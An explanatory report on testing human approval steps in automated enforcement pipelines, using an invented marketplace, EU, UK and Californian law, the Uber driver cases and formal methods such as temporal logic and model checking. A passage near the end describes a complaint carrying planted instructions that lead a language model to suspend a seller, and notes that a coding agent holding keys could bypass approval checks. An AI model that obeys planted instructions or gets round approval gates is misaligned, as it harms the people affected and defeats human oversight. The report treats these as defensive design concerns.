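# Testing human-in-the-loop controls in automated enforcement pipelines

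## What the human approval step is and what there is to test

Many organisations now use software to detect breaches of their rules and propose a response. A benefits agency's system compares income records and proposes cutting a payment, and a social network's system scans posts and proposes closing an account. Cutting the payment or closing the account is an enforcement action, a step that imposes a burden on someone for a suspected breach. An enforcement pipeline is the chain of steps from detecting the breach to acting on it and hearing any appeal. Because the software makes mistakes, organisations often add an approval step, where the pipeline must stop until an authorised person, the reviewer, approves or rejects the proposal.

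*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, says the safeguard most often proposed for AI in high-stakes settings is human review before any action is taken. Its popularity is not evidence that it works, and it can fail in two different ways: the software may act without waiting for approval, or the reviewer may approve a mistake.

### An enforcement pipeline from detection to appeal

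In this invented example, a seller has traded used cameras for six years without a complaint on Marlow, an online marketplace for second-hand goods. One night a stranger gets her password, logs in from another city and posts eleven listings for new phones at half price. Four buyers pay, receive nothing and complain.

Marlow's monitoring software detects the burst of listings and complaints and opens a case. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, then scores the account at 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how closely the account's recent activity resembles past fraud and does not indicate who was using the account. When a score is above Marlow's threshold of 0.90, the software issues a proposal, which is an enforcement action that the system recommends but has not yet carried out. Here the proposal is to suspend the seller permanently and withhold the money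 in her account.

A real pipeline can have more than one route to the same penalty. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes two in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent account ban. On the first route, violations earn strikes that expire after a year, and Meta disables accounts "at scale" once they reach a set number of strikes. On the second, staff decide case by case whether a single grave violation warrants a ban. The Instagram account in that decision was close to the strike threshold but had not crossed it when internal experts examined it and disabled it for threats of violence against a journalist.

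At Marlow the proposal joins a queue, and a reviewer opens it the next morning. Her screen shows the proposed penalty, the score, the rule at issue, the four complaints, the ten latest listings and a short software-written summary. The login history is on a second tab. It is the only item in the file that suggests a stranger used the account, and nothing on the first screen prompts her to look at it. The choice of what to display matters in practice. When users report an account to Meta, according to the Oversight Board, the company's review covers the profile picture, the name, the strike history and a limited number of recent posts. None of these would by itself reveal a hijacked account. The case drew more than 750 public comments, some from people who said that Meta had disabled their accounts after strangers took them over.

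If the reviewer approves, Marlow's software records who approved which action, on which version of the case, and when. The version is easy to overlook, but the case can change after approval. Suppose the reviewer approves a thirty-day suspension, two more complaints arrive an hour later, and the software raises the penalty to a permanent ban. Nobody has approved the ban, but a record with only a name and the word "approved" wouldn't show that.

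A separate program, the account service, then closes the account, removes the listings and holds the money. Marlow notifies the seller, who may appeal. The Oversight Board asks platforms to give detailed reasons at this stage, including automation's role, and to prioritize human review of edge cases on appeal. Many of the commenters believed that no person had looked at their case even on appeal. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, likewise reports that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI.

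The suspension of the camera seller is a wrongful action, meaning an enforcement action against someone who should not have received it. If the reviewer had rejected the proposal or changed it, say to a temporary lock and a new password, that would have been an override. Similar complaints are easy to find. In *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism*, Lauren Anderson, a Colorado user, told the television station Denver7 that a hacker had entered her Facebook account from several unfamiliar addresses, that Facebook then disabled the account, and that her appeal failed almost at once. Her story doesn't show whether a reviewer at Meta ever opened the case, because an outsider can't distinguish a ban that no person saw from one that a person approved without looking.

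### In the loop, on the loop, or only on appeal

Marlow could have placed its reviewer elsewhere in the pipeline. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. At Marlow, a reviewer in the loop would have to approve a suspension before it happened. A reviewer on the loop would watch a dashboard of suspensions that take effect in an hour unless she stops them.

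An approval gate and a veto window can look almost identical on a screen, and they sit next to each other on an older, widely used scale of levels of automation. A computer that acts once a person approves is at level 5, and one that gives the person a limited time to veto is at level 6. Baum and Laux argue that this single step changes the kind of role the person has. If the reviewer is ill or the queue is too long, a seller's account stays open under an approval gate but closes under a veto window. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, offer a question that sorts most cases: does the machine act unless someone halts it, or does it need a positive instruction?

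Review only on appeal is weaker still, because the suspension is already in force and a person looks at it only if the seller finds and submits the appeal form. It also differs from the delayed supervision that Baum and Laux call asynchronous, in which someone reads the logs every day or week and adjusts how the system behaves in future. An appeal reopens one decision and may leave the classifier unchanged.

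A single pipeline can contain all of these. Marlow might require approval for a permanent suspension but freeze payments to the seller automatically as soon as the score passes 0.90. For a seller who lives off her sales, the freeze may be the heavier burden. The statement that Marlow "has a human in the loop" would then be true only of the suspension, so any test has to begin by listing the actions the statement covers. Such mixtures can be deliberate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with individual approval reserved for cases above a certain value or for vulnerable people, and lighter monitoring for the rest.

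Writers use the phrase "human oversight" for all of these arrangements, so it does not help to tell them apart. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what a system does. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses it for both in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, refers to people who can "disregard, override or reverse" an output, a description that fits an appeals officer who lifts a suspension. Baum and Laux reserve the term for people on the loop who are prepared and able to intervene. On their account, a reviewer who must approve every case is a component of the process, and she oversees it only if she also takes on that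 on-the-loop role.

Their proposal is, as they say, a recommendation about terminology. General usage has not followed it so far, although *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts it. For testing, it matters more that an organisation states which arrangement it uses than which meaning of the term prevails. Wilson and colleagues argue that many organisations have an interest in not stating this, because a vague mention of a human in the loop makes a system look good without disclosing what the human does.

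### Two claims that need separate tests

An organisation that relies on an approval step is making two claims, either of which can be true when the other is false. The gate claim, which concerns software and access rights, is that no enforcement action can happen without an approval. The judgement claim, which concerns people and their working conditions, is that the approval reflects a judgement able to catch errors.

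Suppose Marlow's account service blocks every request that lacks a matching approval record. The reviewer has 300 proposals to clear in a shift of seven and a half hours, or ninety seconds each, and the login history takes forty seconds to load. She reads the summary, sees four complaints and approves. The camera seller loses her account, even though the block worked and the approval record is complete and correct in every field.

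Now suppose instead that the reviewer has twenty minutes for each case, opens the login history, sees the unfamiliar city and rejects the proposal. But Marlow also runs a nightly clean-up program, written before the approval step existed, which sends every account with a score above 0.90 to the account service. The service accepts any request from inside Marlow's network, so at two in the morning it suspends the seller the reviewer cleared the previous afternoon. The clean-up program is a bypass path, a way for an action to happen without going through the approval step. A bypass path need not look like a fault. If Marlow's managers let proposals older than 24 hours go through automatically to keep the queue short, they have turned the gate into a veto window, though the diagram in the compliance file may still show a gate.

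The judgement claim is likely to be the harder one to meet. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, describes how Poland's employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the formal authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS reports a similar gap between formal and actual review in Australia's automated welfare debt system.

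Reviewers can wrongly approve a proposal through rubber-stamping or automation bias. Rubber-stamping is approving proposals without judging them, as the hurried reviewer at Marlow does. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Even a reviewer with plenty of time can show this bias if she opens the login history, notices the strange city and decides that the classifier must have taken it into account. More time per case ought to reduce rubber-stamping but may do little for automation bias. The EDPS observes that when either becomes the norm, the process is in effect automated, and it cites the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make under the influence of a system's recommendations.

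*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS summarises as four: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. At Marlow, these mean a reject button that works, a login history the reviewer can easily check, a manager who does not punish overrides, and a reviewer who is trying to get the case right and not merely to clear the queue. The reject button bears on both claims, because even excellent judgement has no effect if the account service ignores rejections.

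*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that proper review takes the time, attention and expertise that automation was meant to save, so a sceptic may say that no organisation will pay for all this. The paper is chiefly about general-purpose AI, which takes over the analysis itself. It accepts that people can oversee a narrow tool if they are able to place its output in a wider context. Marlow's classifier is a narrow tool, but the written summary on the reviewer's screen is closer to general-purpose AI because it does part of her thinking for her.

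### What would count as evidence

The gate claim is absolute, so a single suspension without a valid approval refutes it. The judgement claim is a matter of degree, and the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject, is not enough to test it. Suppose that Marlow's classifier proposes 1,000 suspensions a week, 50 of them wrong, and that reviewers reject 50. The override rate is 5% whether they reject exactly the wrong ones or choose 50 at random, but random rejection would catch only two or three of the wrong ones on average and let the other 47 or 48 through. To tell the two apart, a tester needs proposals whose right answer is known independently of the reviewer.

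Langer and colleagues describe methods ranging from checklists to empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist confirms that a stop button exists, or that staff have heard of automation bias. In an empirical test, reviewers work for a set period while testers measure whether they detect and correct faulty outputs. Checklists take few resources, but an auditor who relies on them risks assuming that the reviewers are effective instead of testing it. Empirical tests take more resources, their results may not carry over to other settings, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat them as systems and staff change.

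They discuss the people more than the software. Testing the gate claim requires separate methods, largely from engineering and auditing. Legal standards determine what an organisation must show, and the following kinds of evidence can help show it.

| Kind of evidence | What it involves | Gate claim | Judgement claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design proof | Showing from the design that every route to an action passes the approval step | Yes, if the running system matches the design | No |
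| Software tests | Trying to trigger actions without a valid approval | Yes, for the routes that testers try | No |
| Audit of records | Reconciliation: matching every action carried out against an approval record and listing those without one | Yes, for past actions, if the logs are complete | Hints only, such as approvals within seconds |
| Experiments | Giving people cases with known answers and some wrong machine advice | No | Yes, under study conditions |
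| Planted errors | Putting proposals known to be wrong among real ones | No | Yes, in daily work |
| Data from systems in use | Counting overrides and the share of appealed actions that the organisation undoes | No | In part, since the classifier's accuracy also moves the figures |
| Workload studies | Measuring cases, time and support per reviewer | No | Can show that careful review is impossible, not that it happens |
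| Official investigations | Reconstructing what went wrong in one system | Yes, after the harm | Yes, after the harm |

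## What the law requires the human to have done

Several laws require a person to take part in automated decisions, but they place that person at different points in the pipeline and describe the task in words such as "meaningful", which don't refer to anything a tester can observe. The provisions below require conditions that would allow a reviewer to catch errors, such as authority, information and competence, but none sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Courts are left to infer from the evidence whether anyone really reviewed the case.

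### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law allows it. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

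A human can take part before the decision is made, so that it is no longer "solely" automated and falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Alternatively, a human can intervene afterwards, as a safeguard for a decision that remains automated. A tester needs to know which of these the organisation relies on. If it claims the exception for contracts, there may be no approval step to test, only a channel for requesting human intervention.

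European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017, and revised them in 2018, to stop organisations from escaping Article 22 with a nominal reviewer. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the central passages: oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, as *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) notes, and must consider all the relevant data.

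In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 of the GDPR to a step before the human decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

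The ruling concerns credit, so applying it to enforcement is an inference. But its reasoning seems to fit a marketplace that buys fraud scores from a vendor and suspends nearly everyone who scores above 0.90. A tester can count how often the outcome differs from the one the score indicates. A low count does not prove a breach, because the score may be accurate, so the tester also has to check the case files for reasons for the decision other than the score.

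The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent in June 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Assessing this includes considering how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's behaviour or characteristics. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions that do not involve sensitive data, such as health records, provided that they inform the person and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. A British company whose reviewers are found to be nominal has therefore not necessarily broken the law by automating, but it owes the people affected those safeguards and may have failed to provide them because it believed its reviewers counted as meaningful involvement.

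### Why Uber's reviewers did not count

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. Two cases were about access to data. The dispute over reviewers arose in the third, which four Uber drivers brought after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

Uber told the court that its software looked for fraud with dozens of rules and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Internal protocols required the two to analyse facts beyond the software's output. They also had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which summarises the case at first instance. On paper, this approval step is stricter than Marlow's, where a single reviewer decides.

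The lower court had accepted Uber's argument about its reviewers, but the appeal court overturned that finding and held that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated, according to Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' lawyer. Uber had said that its team in Kraków investigated every case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that, in the court's view, the company had not shown that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The judges had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after the first warning and temporary block and then decided their cases based on those conversations. Uber had also left the employees' qualifications unclear, according to an account in the AI Incident Database that takes the drivers' side.

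The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber stated, without dispute, that its staff had interviewed him before the deactivation. The court found this enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

Uber described the risk team's procedure but produced no evidence of it in practice, so the judges did not examine, or need to examine, whether the team's decisions were right. Case files or a count of blocked drivers whom the team had cleared would probably have helped. The interview is a weaker indicator than its weight in the judgment suggests, because an employee can interview a driver and still follow the software. But a tester can verify that an interview took place.

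The finding also determined what Uber had to disclose. The court read the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic as covering only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. He prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that proves meaningful human review also avoids the duty to explain the decision's logic. Uber did owe this explanation to the three drivers who won. In October 2023 a court ordered €584,000 in penalty payments for non-compliance, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

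In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different failure. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, reports that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. In the 2023 case, people had been present and the court examined what they did. Of the two claims set out earlier, the court rejected Uber's judgement claim and the regulator rejected its gate claim.

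Uber disputes the finding and will appeal. It told Reuters (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The regulator treated a temporary block as a decision in its own right because a blocked driver earns nothing. Marlow's automatic freeze on payments could fall under Article 22 for the same reason, even if the company thinks of it as a holding measure.

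### Platforms and high-risk systems

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. This duty does not cover the first enforcement action. If only this law applied, Marlow could suspend the camera seller with no human involved, as long as a qualified employee supervised the decision on her complaint. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, questions whether later review can correct errors or prevent harm once an automated removal has already caused them. Article 22 of the GDPR may give people who earn their living through their accounts some protection against fully automated suspension. Outside auditors also check the largest platforms' compliance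 with the Digital Services Act each year.

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to grant or cut benefits and that employers use to decide on dismissals. Marlow's classifier is probably not one of them. A high-risk system's design must allow people to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. Most of these are abilities the reviewer must have, so a checklist alone cannot establish whether an organisation meets Article 14.

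Article 14(5) sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a camera feed to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Uber also required two people to agree. The legal requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are the fields in which a false match can do the most harm. The word "separately" matters for testing because, if the second person sees the first one's answer before looking at the images, the log will contain two confirmations that may reflect only one judgement.

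These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Dismissals in California

US law has no general counterpart to Article 22. Federal tax law has long required a supervisor's written approval for many penalties. Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas restrict automated tools in employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The California act, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

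GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which has two tiers. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must then receive written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The act does not define "primarily".

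The act is weak on what counts as corroboration. The reviewer may use personnel files, work product or witness interviews, but she may also use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a faulty time clock records a warehouse worker as late on nine mornings and the software proposes dismissal. A manager who opens the same clock records, counts nine late arrivals and signs has arguably corroborated the output, though she has added nothing that could reveal the fault. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that in June 2026 the bill still required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", which would have been harder to satisfy this way. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the act also does not expressly cover independent contractors, though the version that the governor vetoed in 2025 did.

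The rule on proof is stricter. Once a claimant or the authorities show that an employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it either did not primarily rely on the system or complied. That will be difficult without records of its reviewers' work. The civil penalty, however, is only $500 per violation.

### From legal wording to observable facts

The table translates each duty into something a tester could look for. These are interpretations, and a court might require more or accept less.

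| Rule | Legal wording | Observable fact | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and guidelines | "Meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" | The reviewer can change the outcome, and case files show what she examined | Reviewers cannot reject a proposal, or the organisation cannot produce one case that shows an actual review |
| SCHUFA ruling | The decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score | How often outcomes depart from the score, and the reasons on file | Outcomes follow the score almost always and the files give no other reason |
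| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "Meaningful human involvement" | What the reviewer considered besides the profile | The profile alone settles the case, and the person receives none of the safeguards |
| Digital Services Act Article 20(6) | Complaint decisions not "solely" automated | A qualified employee supervises the decision on each complaint | The system rejects complaints and no employee is involved |
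| AI Act Article 14(4) | Able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output | In a trial, a reviewer rejects an output and the system obeys | The action goes ahead, or the reviewer cannot find out how to stop it |
| AI Act Article 14(5) | "Separately verified and confirmed" by at least two people | Two trained people record their findings independently before anyone acts | One person uses both logins, or the second only countersigns |
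| California SB 947 | A human must "corroborate the decision" | The file names the evidence the reviewer used, with a date before the decision | The notice to the employee claims corroboration and the file contains none |

### The regulators' testing advice

Two data protection authorities have gone further than the statutes and described how to organise such checks. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) publishes an audit toolkit for AI. *Human review*, the part on reviewers, warns that without structured testing an organisation may not notice that reviews are ineffective or are not happening. The ICO expects a written test plan with test criteria, the sampling method and size, target accuracy rates and an acceptable tolerance for error. The organisation should also log every override with its reasons and report the test results to senior management. Reviewers need training, independence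 and a caseload that leaves enough time for each case.

The toolkit contains no figures, so each organisation must choose its own, and a careless choice can make the test worthless. Suppose Marlow, where 5% of proposals are wrong, wants its reviewers to catch 90% of the wrong ones. A sample of 100 proposals will contain about five wrong ones. Reviewers who meet the target would miss at least one of the five in about 41% of samples (1 − 0.9⁵), while reviewers who catch only 60% would catch all five in about 8% (0.6⁵). To see 50 wrong proposals, Marlow would need to re-examine about 1,000, a full week's output, and establish the right answer for each.

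One optional measure is "mystery shopping", in which, in the ICO's words, "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". The wording is unclear, but it most likely means that testers give a reviewer who disagrees with the system false support for the system's answer, to see whether the reviewer sticks to their own judgement. The ICO also considers the opposite risk, that reviewers introduce their own errors, and expects organisations to be able to reopen decisions if, for example, there is "one rogue human reviewer".

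The Dutch authority's guidance focuses more on what a person can add. Its consultation draft of March 2025 covers the human, the technology, the process and governance, and the authority says it is not a checklist. If assessors (reviewers) have no room to weigh facts beyond those the algorithm used, the decision may still count as solely automated. The authority asks organisations, among other things, whether assessors have more information than the algorithm and how they can go against it.

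The Dutch Data Protection Authority illustrates this with small cases that a tester could use with little change. A misplaced comma turns an ordinary amount into a suspiciously large one. An address field is empty because the person's address is protected. A warehouse employee clocks in late after a dental appointment. In each case, the algorithm flags a problem that a person with the right information should quickly be able to explain, so a reviewer who approves the proposal either lacked the information or did not use it. Some of the draft's other examples concern pressure on the assessor. An intermediary who handles claims for insurers tells assessors not to decide in policyholders' favor too often. A recruiter who doubts a candidate after an interview begins to distrust her own impression because the algorithm gave the candidate a 9. The authority also warns that people have biases too,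 and it does not assume that they judge better than machines.

### Whether the duties invite token review

Lawyers disagree about whether duties in this form protect anyone. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Schwemer and Koivisto argue that such duties risk creating the appearance of oversight without the substance. They say Article 14 of the AI Act presumes almost superhuman overseers, who monitor, interpret and stop systems they may not understand. They want clearer shared definitions of oversight, intervention and review, and empirical evidence about the quality and timing of human input. The researcher Ben Green goes further and argues that these duties lend legitimacy to tools that people cannot supervise. Organisations have an incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer, who costs little and whose presence, if nobody looks closely, takes the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

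The Amsterdam judgment supports the view that the law already gives courts enough guidance. BDK Advokati finds specific requirements in it: a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, a review based on all relevant data, and a real opportunity for the person to respond before the decision. Open wording also has an advantage over a detailed list, because the "meaningful" standard let the judges examine what the reviewers had done. Uber had two reviewers, a unanimity rule and written protocols, and might well have satisfied a statute that required exactly those things.

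The standard is still loose, since two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same risk team. It was effective on appeal because the judges expected Uber to prove its account, and the Californian legislature has now put a similar burden of proof into statute. Where the person affected has to prove that a review lacked substance, the critics are probably right, because the organisation holds the evidence. Enforcement is slow even when the burden is on the company. The deactivations behind the 2026 fine took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber's appeal is still to come.

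## Proving from the design that no action can run without approval

In its 2026 decision against Uber, the Dutch regulator found that the company had deactivated some drivers with no human involved, which Uber disputes. Engineers can check whether a pipeline's design allows this before it goes live. They state exactly what must never happen, describe the design as a set of states and steps, and check that no sequence of steps leads to that outcome.

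### Stating the requirement

At Marlow, the invented marketplace, the account service may carry out an action only if an authorised person has already approved that same action on the same version of the case, and the approval has not expired or been used.

A program can check this sentence once someone has translated it into past-time temporal logic, which adds operators for earlier moments to ordinary logic. Basin, Klaedtke and Müller, in *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic*, describe a form that also handles variables and clock times. If Marlow's approvals expire after eight hours, the requirement becomes:

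```
□ ∀p,a,v.  execute(p,a,v) →
     ( ∃r. ◆[0,8h] ( approve(p,r,a,v) ∧ authorised(r) ) )
   ∧ ( ¬ ● ◆ ∃a′,v′. execute(p,a′,v′) )
```

Here *execute(p,a,v)* means that the account service carries out action *a* under approval number *p* while the case is at version *v*. The action includes the account and the exact penalty. *Approve(p,r,a,v)* means that reviewer *r* issues approval *p* for action *a* on version *v*.

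| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| □ | At every moment of the run |
| ∀, ∃ | For every; there is at least one |
| → | If the left side holds, the right side must hold |
| ◆[0,8h] | At some moment in the last eight hours |
| ◆ | At some moment up to now |
| ● | At the moment just before this one |
| ∧, ¬ | And; not |

The second line of the formula requires a matching approval from an authorised reviewer within the last eight hours. The third line forbids any earlier action under the same approval number. The formula assumes that each approval has its own number and that events happen one at a time.

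Organisations outside enforcement have rules of the same form. Basin's slides for a talk of the same title use the example of an institute where an employee's manager must approve a report at most ten days before it is published. The logic can also express separation of duty, a topic of *Monitoring security policies with metric first-order temporal logic* (2010), by the same three authors. If Marlow's staff could file cases by hand, an extra condition would require someone other than the filer to approve each case.

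The requirement that no action runs without approval is a safety property. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) informally describe such a property as stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, defines it formally as a property for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If Marlow suspends the camera seller at 10:30 without an approval, a reviewer who approves the suspension at 10:45 does not undo the violation. One such run refutes the gate claim, but no number of runs without a violation establishes it, because the next run may differ. A proof is therefore useful because it can cover every possible run.

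The requirement that every appeal eventually gets an answer is a liveness property, so no finite wait can disprove it. A gate that blocks every action satisfies the safety requirement that no action runs without approval, so engineers should also check that a properly approved action can go through.

### The check belongs where the action happens

The reference monitor is the idea that makes such proofs feasible. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The monitor must be tamper-proof, it must always run, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

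Anderson explained why GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, could not meet these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check for most of its own code, which did work on users' behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely.

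Saltzer and Schroeder named the second requirement complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extended it beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which includes the nightly clean-up program that bypasses Marlow's reviewers. They also advised suspicion of any design that remembers the result of an earlier check, since someone must update that result when authority changes. The same concern applies to an approval waiting in a queue, because it is a remembered result.

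Suppose Marlow's detection software requests approval and then sends the account service a command to act. The guarantee depends on the software requesting approval every time. If Marlow replaces part of the software with a language model that reads complaints and can call other programs, a buyer could write a complaint containing instructions to suspend the seller at once. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore places the control outside the model and requires approval gates to hold even when the model follows instructions planted in its input.

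At Marlow, the account service should itself require approval before it acts. Engineers can then leave the classifier's behaviour out of the proof and analyse only a short piece of ordinary code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, suggests treating a language model's outputs as arbitrary choices, so that the proof covers whatever the model might request.

This works only if no other program can close accounts. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (*Guarded Commits*, 2026) call this condition credential confinement, meaning that only the component that checks approvals holds the password or key for the action. They note that people who approved code changes on GitHub used to hold the key needed to make the change, but an AI agent may now hold it while the person reviews elsewhere. Some coding assistants typically run commands with access to the user's keys, so an agent that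 tried to bypass the approval check could do so.

A separate program that only reads Marlow's logs is no substitute, because it could report a wrongful suspension only after it had happened. Hublet, Basin and Krstić prove in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* that every enforceable policy is a safety property, but that some safety properties are not enforceable because the enforcer must be able to control the relevant events. Their example is a controller that can keep doors shut but cannot stop people from knocking.

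### Tying an approval to one version of the case

The account service needs a precise record of each approval to check. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which concerns software that writes code, represents an approval as a receipt recording the approver, action, target, version, scope, time of issue and whether anyone has used it. The receipt is valid only if the approver is on the trusted list, the target and version match the current ones, the action falls within the scope, and it is fresh and unused. Because the version must match, each new version of a plan needs its own approval.

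A system can detect changes by storing a hash, a short code computed from the content that in practice changes whenever the content does. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires every approval to include a hash, the type of decision and the approver's role.

Deciding what the version should cover is harder. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice is unchanged, but the old approval no longer releases the money, because the design also binds the approval to the surrounding state. At Marlow, a version that covered only the proposed penalty would not change when the login history gained an entry, while one that covered every visit to the seller's page would keep cancelling approvals over irrelevant changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues also bind each approval to the version of the policy,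 so a change in Marlow's fraud rules would void approvals given under the old ones.

An expiry time alone is a crude substitute, because the same delay can matter much more in one setting than in another. *Approved Too Late* (2026) measured how often automated verdicts changed when the check came eight steps later, and found a range from 5.3% to 48.4% across five simulated environments. The study did not involve human reviewers or enforcement cases, so Marlow can't use its figures to decide how long an approval should last.

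### A worked model check

A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system, works through every state the system can reach, and tests whether the requirement holds. If it doesn't, the checker returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that breaks the requirement. Marlow's suspension process is small enough to check by hand. In the first design below, the account service confirms that the case has an approval but ignores the version.

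| State | Meaning | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|
| WAITING | The case has no approval | Reviewer approves: APPROVED. Reviewer rejects: REJECTED. New evidence arrives: WAITING |
| APPROVED | The approval matches the current version | Account service suspends the seller: SUSPENDED. New evidence arrives: STALE |
| STALE | The approval is for an earlier version | Account service suspends the seller: SUSPENDED. New evidence arrives: STALE |
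| SUSPENDED | The seller has lost her account | None |
| REJECTED | The proposal is closed | None |

In this model the requirement is that the account service suspends a seller only from APPROVED. The checker starts at WAITING, follows every step and finds this run:

WAITING → APPROVED → STALE → SUSPENDED

A reviewer approves the suspension at 10:00. At 10:20 the seller reports that a stranger has taken over her account, and the software adds her message to the case, creating version 2. At 10:30 the account service finds an approval and suspends her, although the reviewer never saw the message, which might have changed the decision.

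Marlow repairs the design by making the account service compare the approval's version with the current version and return the proposal to the queue if they differ. In the STALE row, the step to SUSPENDED becomes a step to WAITING. The checker then starts again. WAITING leads to itself, APPROVED or REJECTED; APPROVED leads to SUSPENDED or STALE; and STALE leads to itself or WAITING. Only APPROVED now leads to SUSPENDED, so the requirement holds, and the process can still suspend someone when it should. The result covers any number of changes to the evidence, because the states record only whether the approval matches.

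The comparison and the suspension have to be one indivisible step. If the account service compares the versions and suspends the seller a second later, her message can arrive in between. This danger does not appear in the table, which combines the two into one step. A model with a separate CHECKED state between APPROVED and SUSPENDED would show it.

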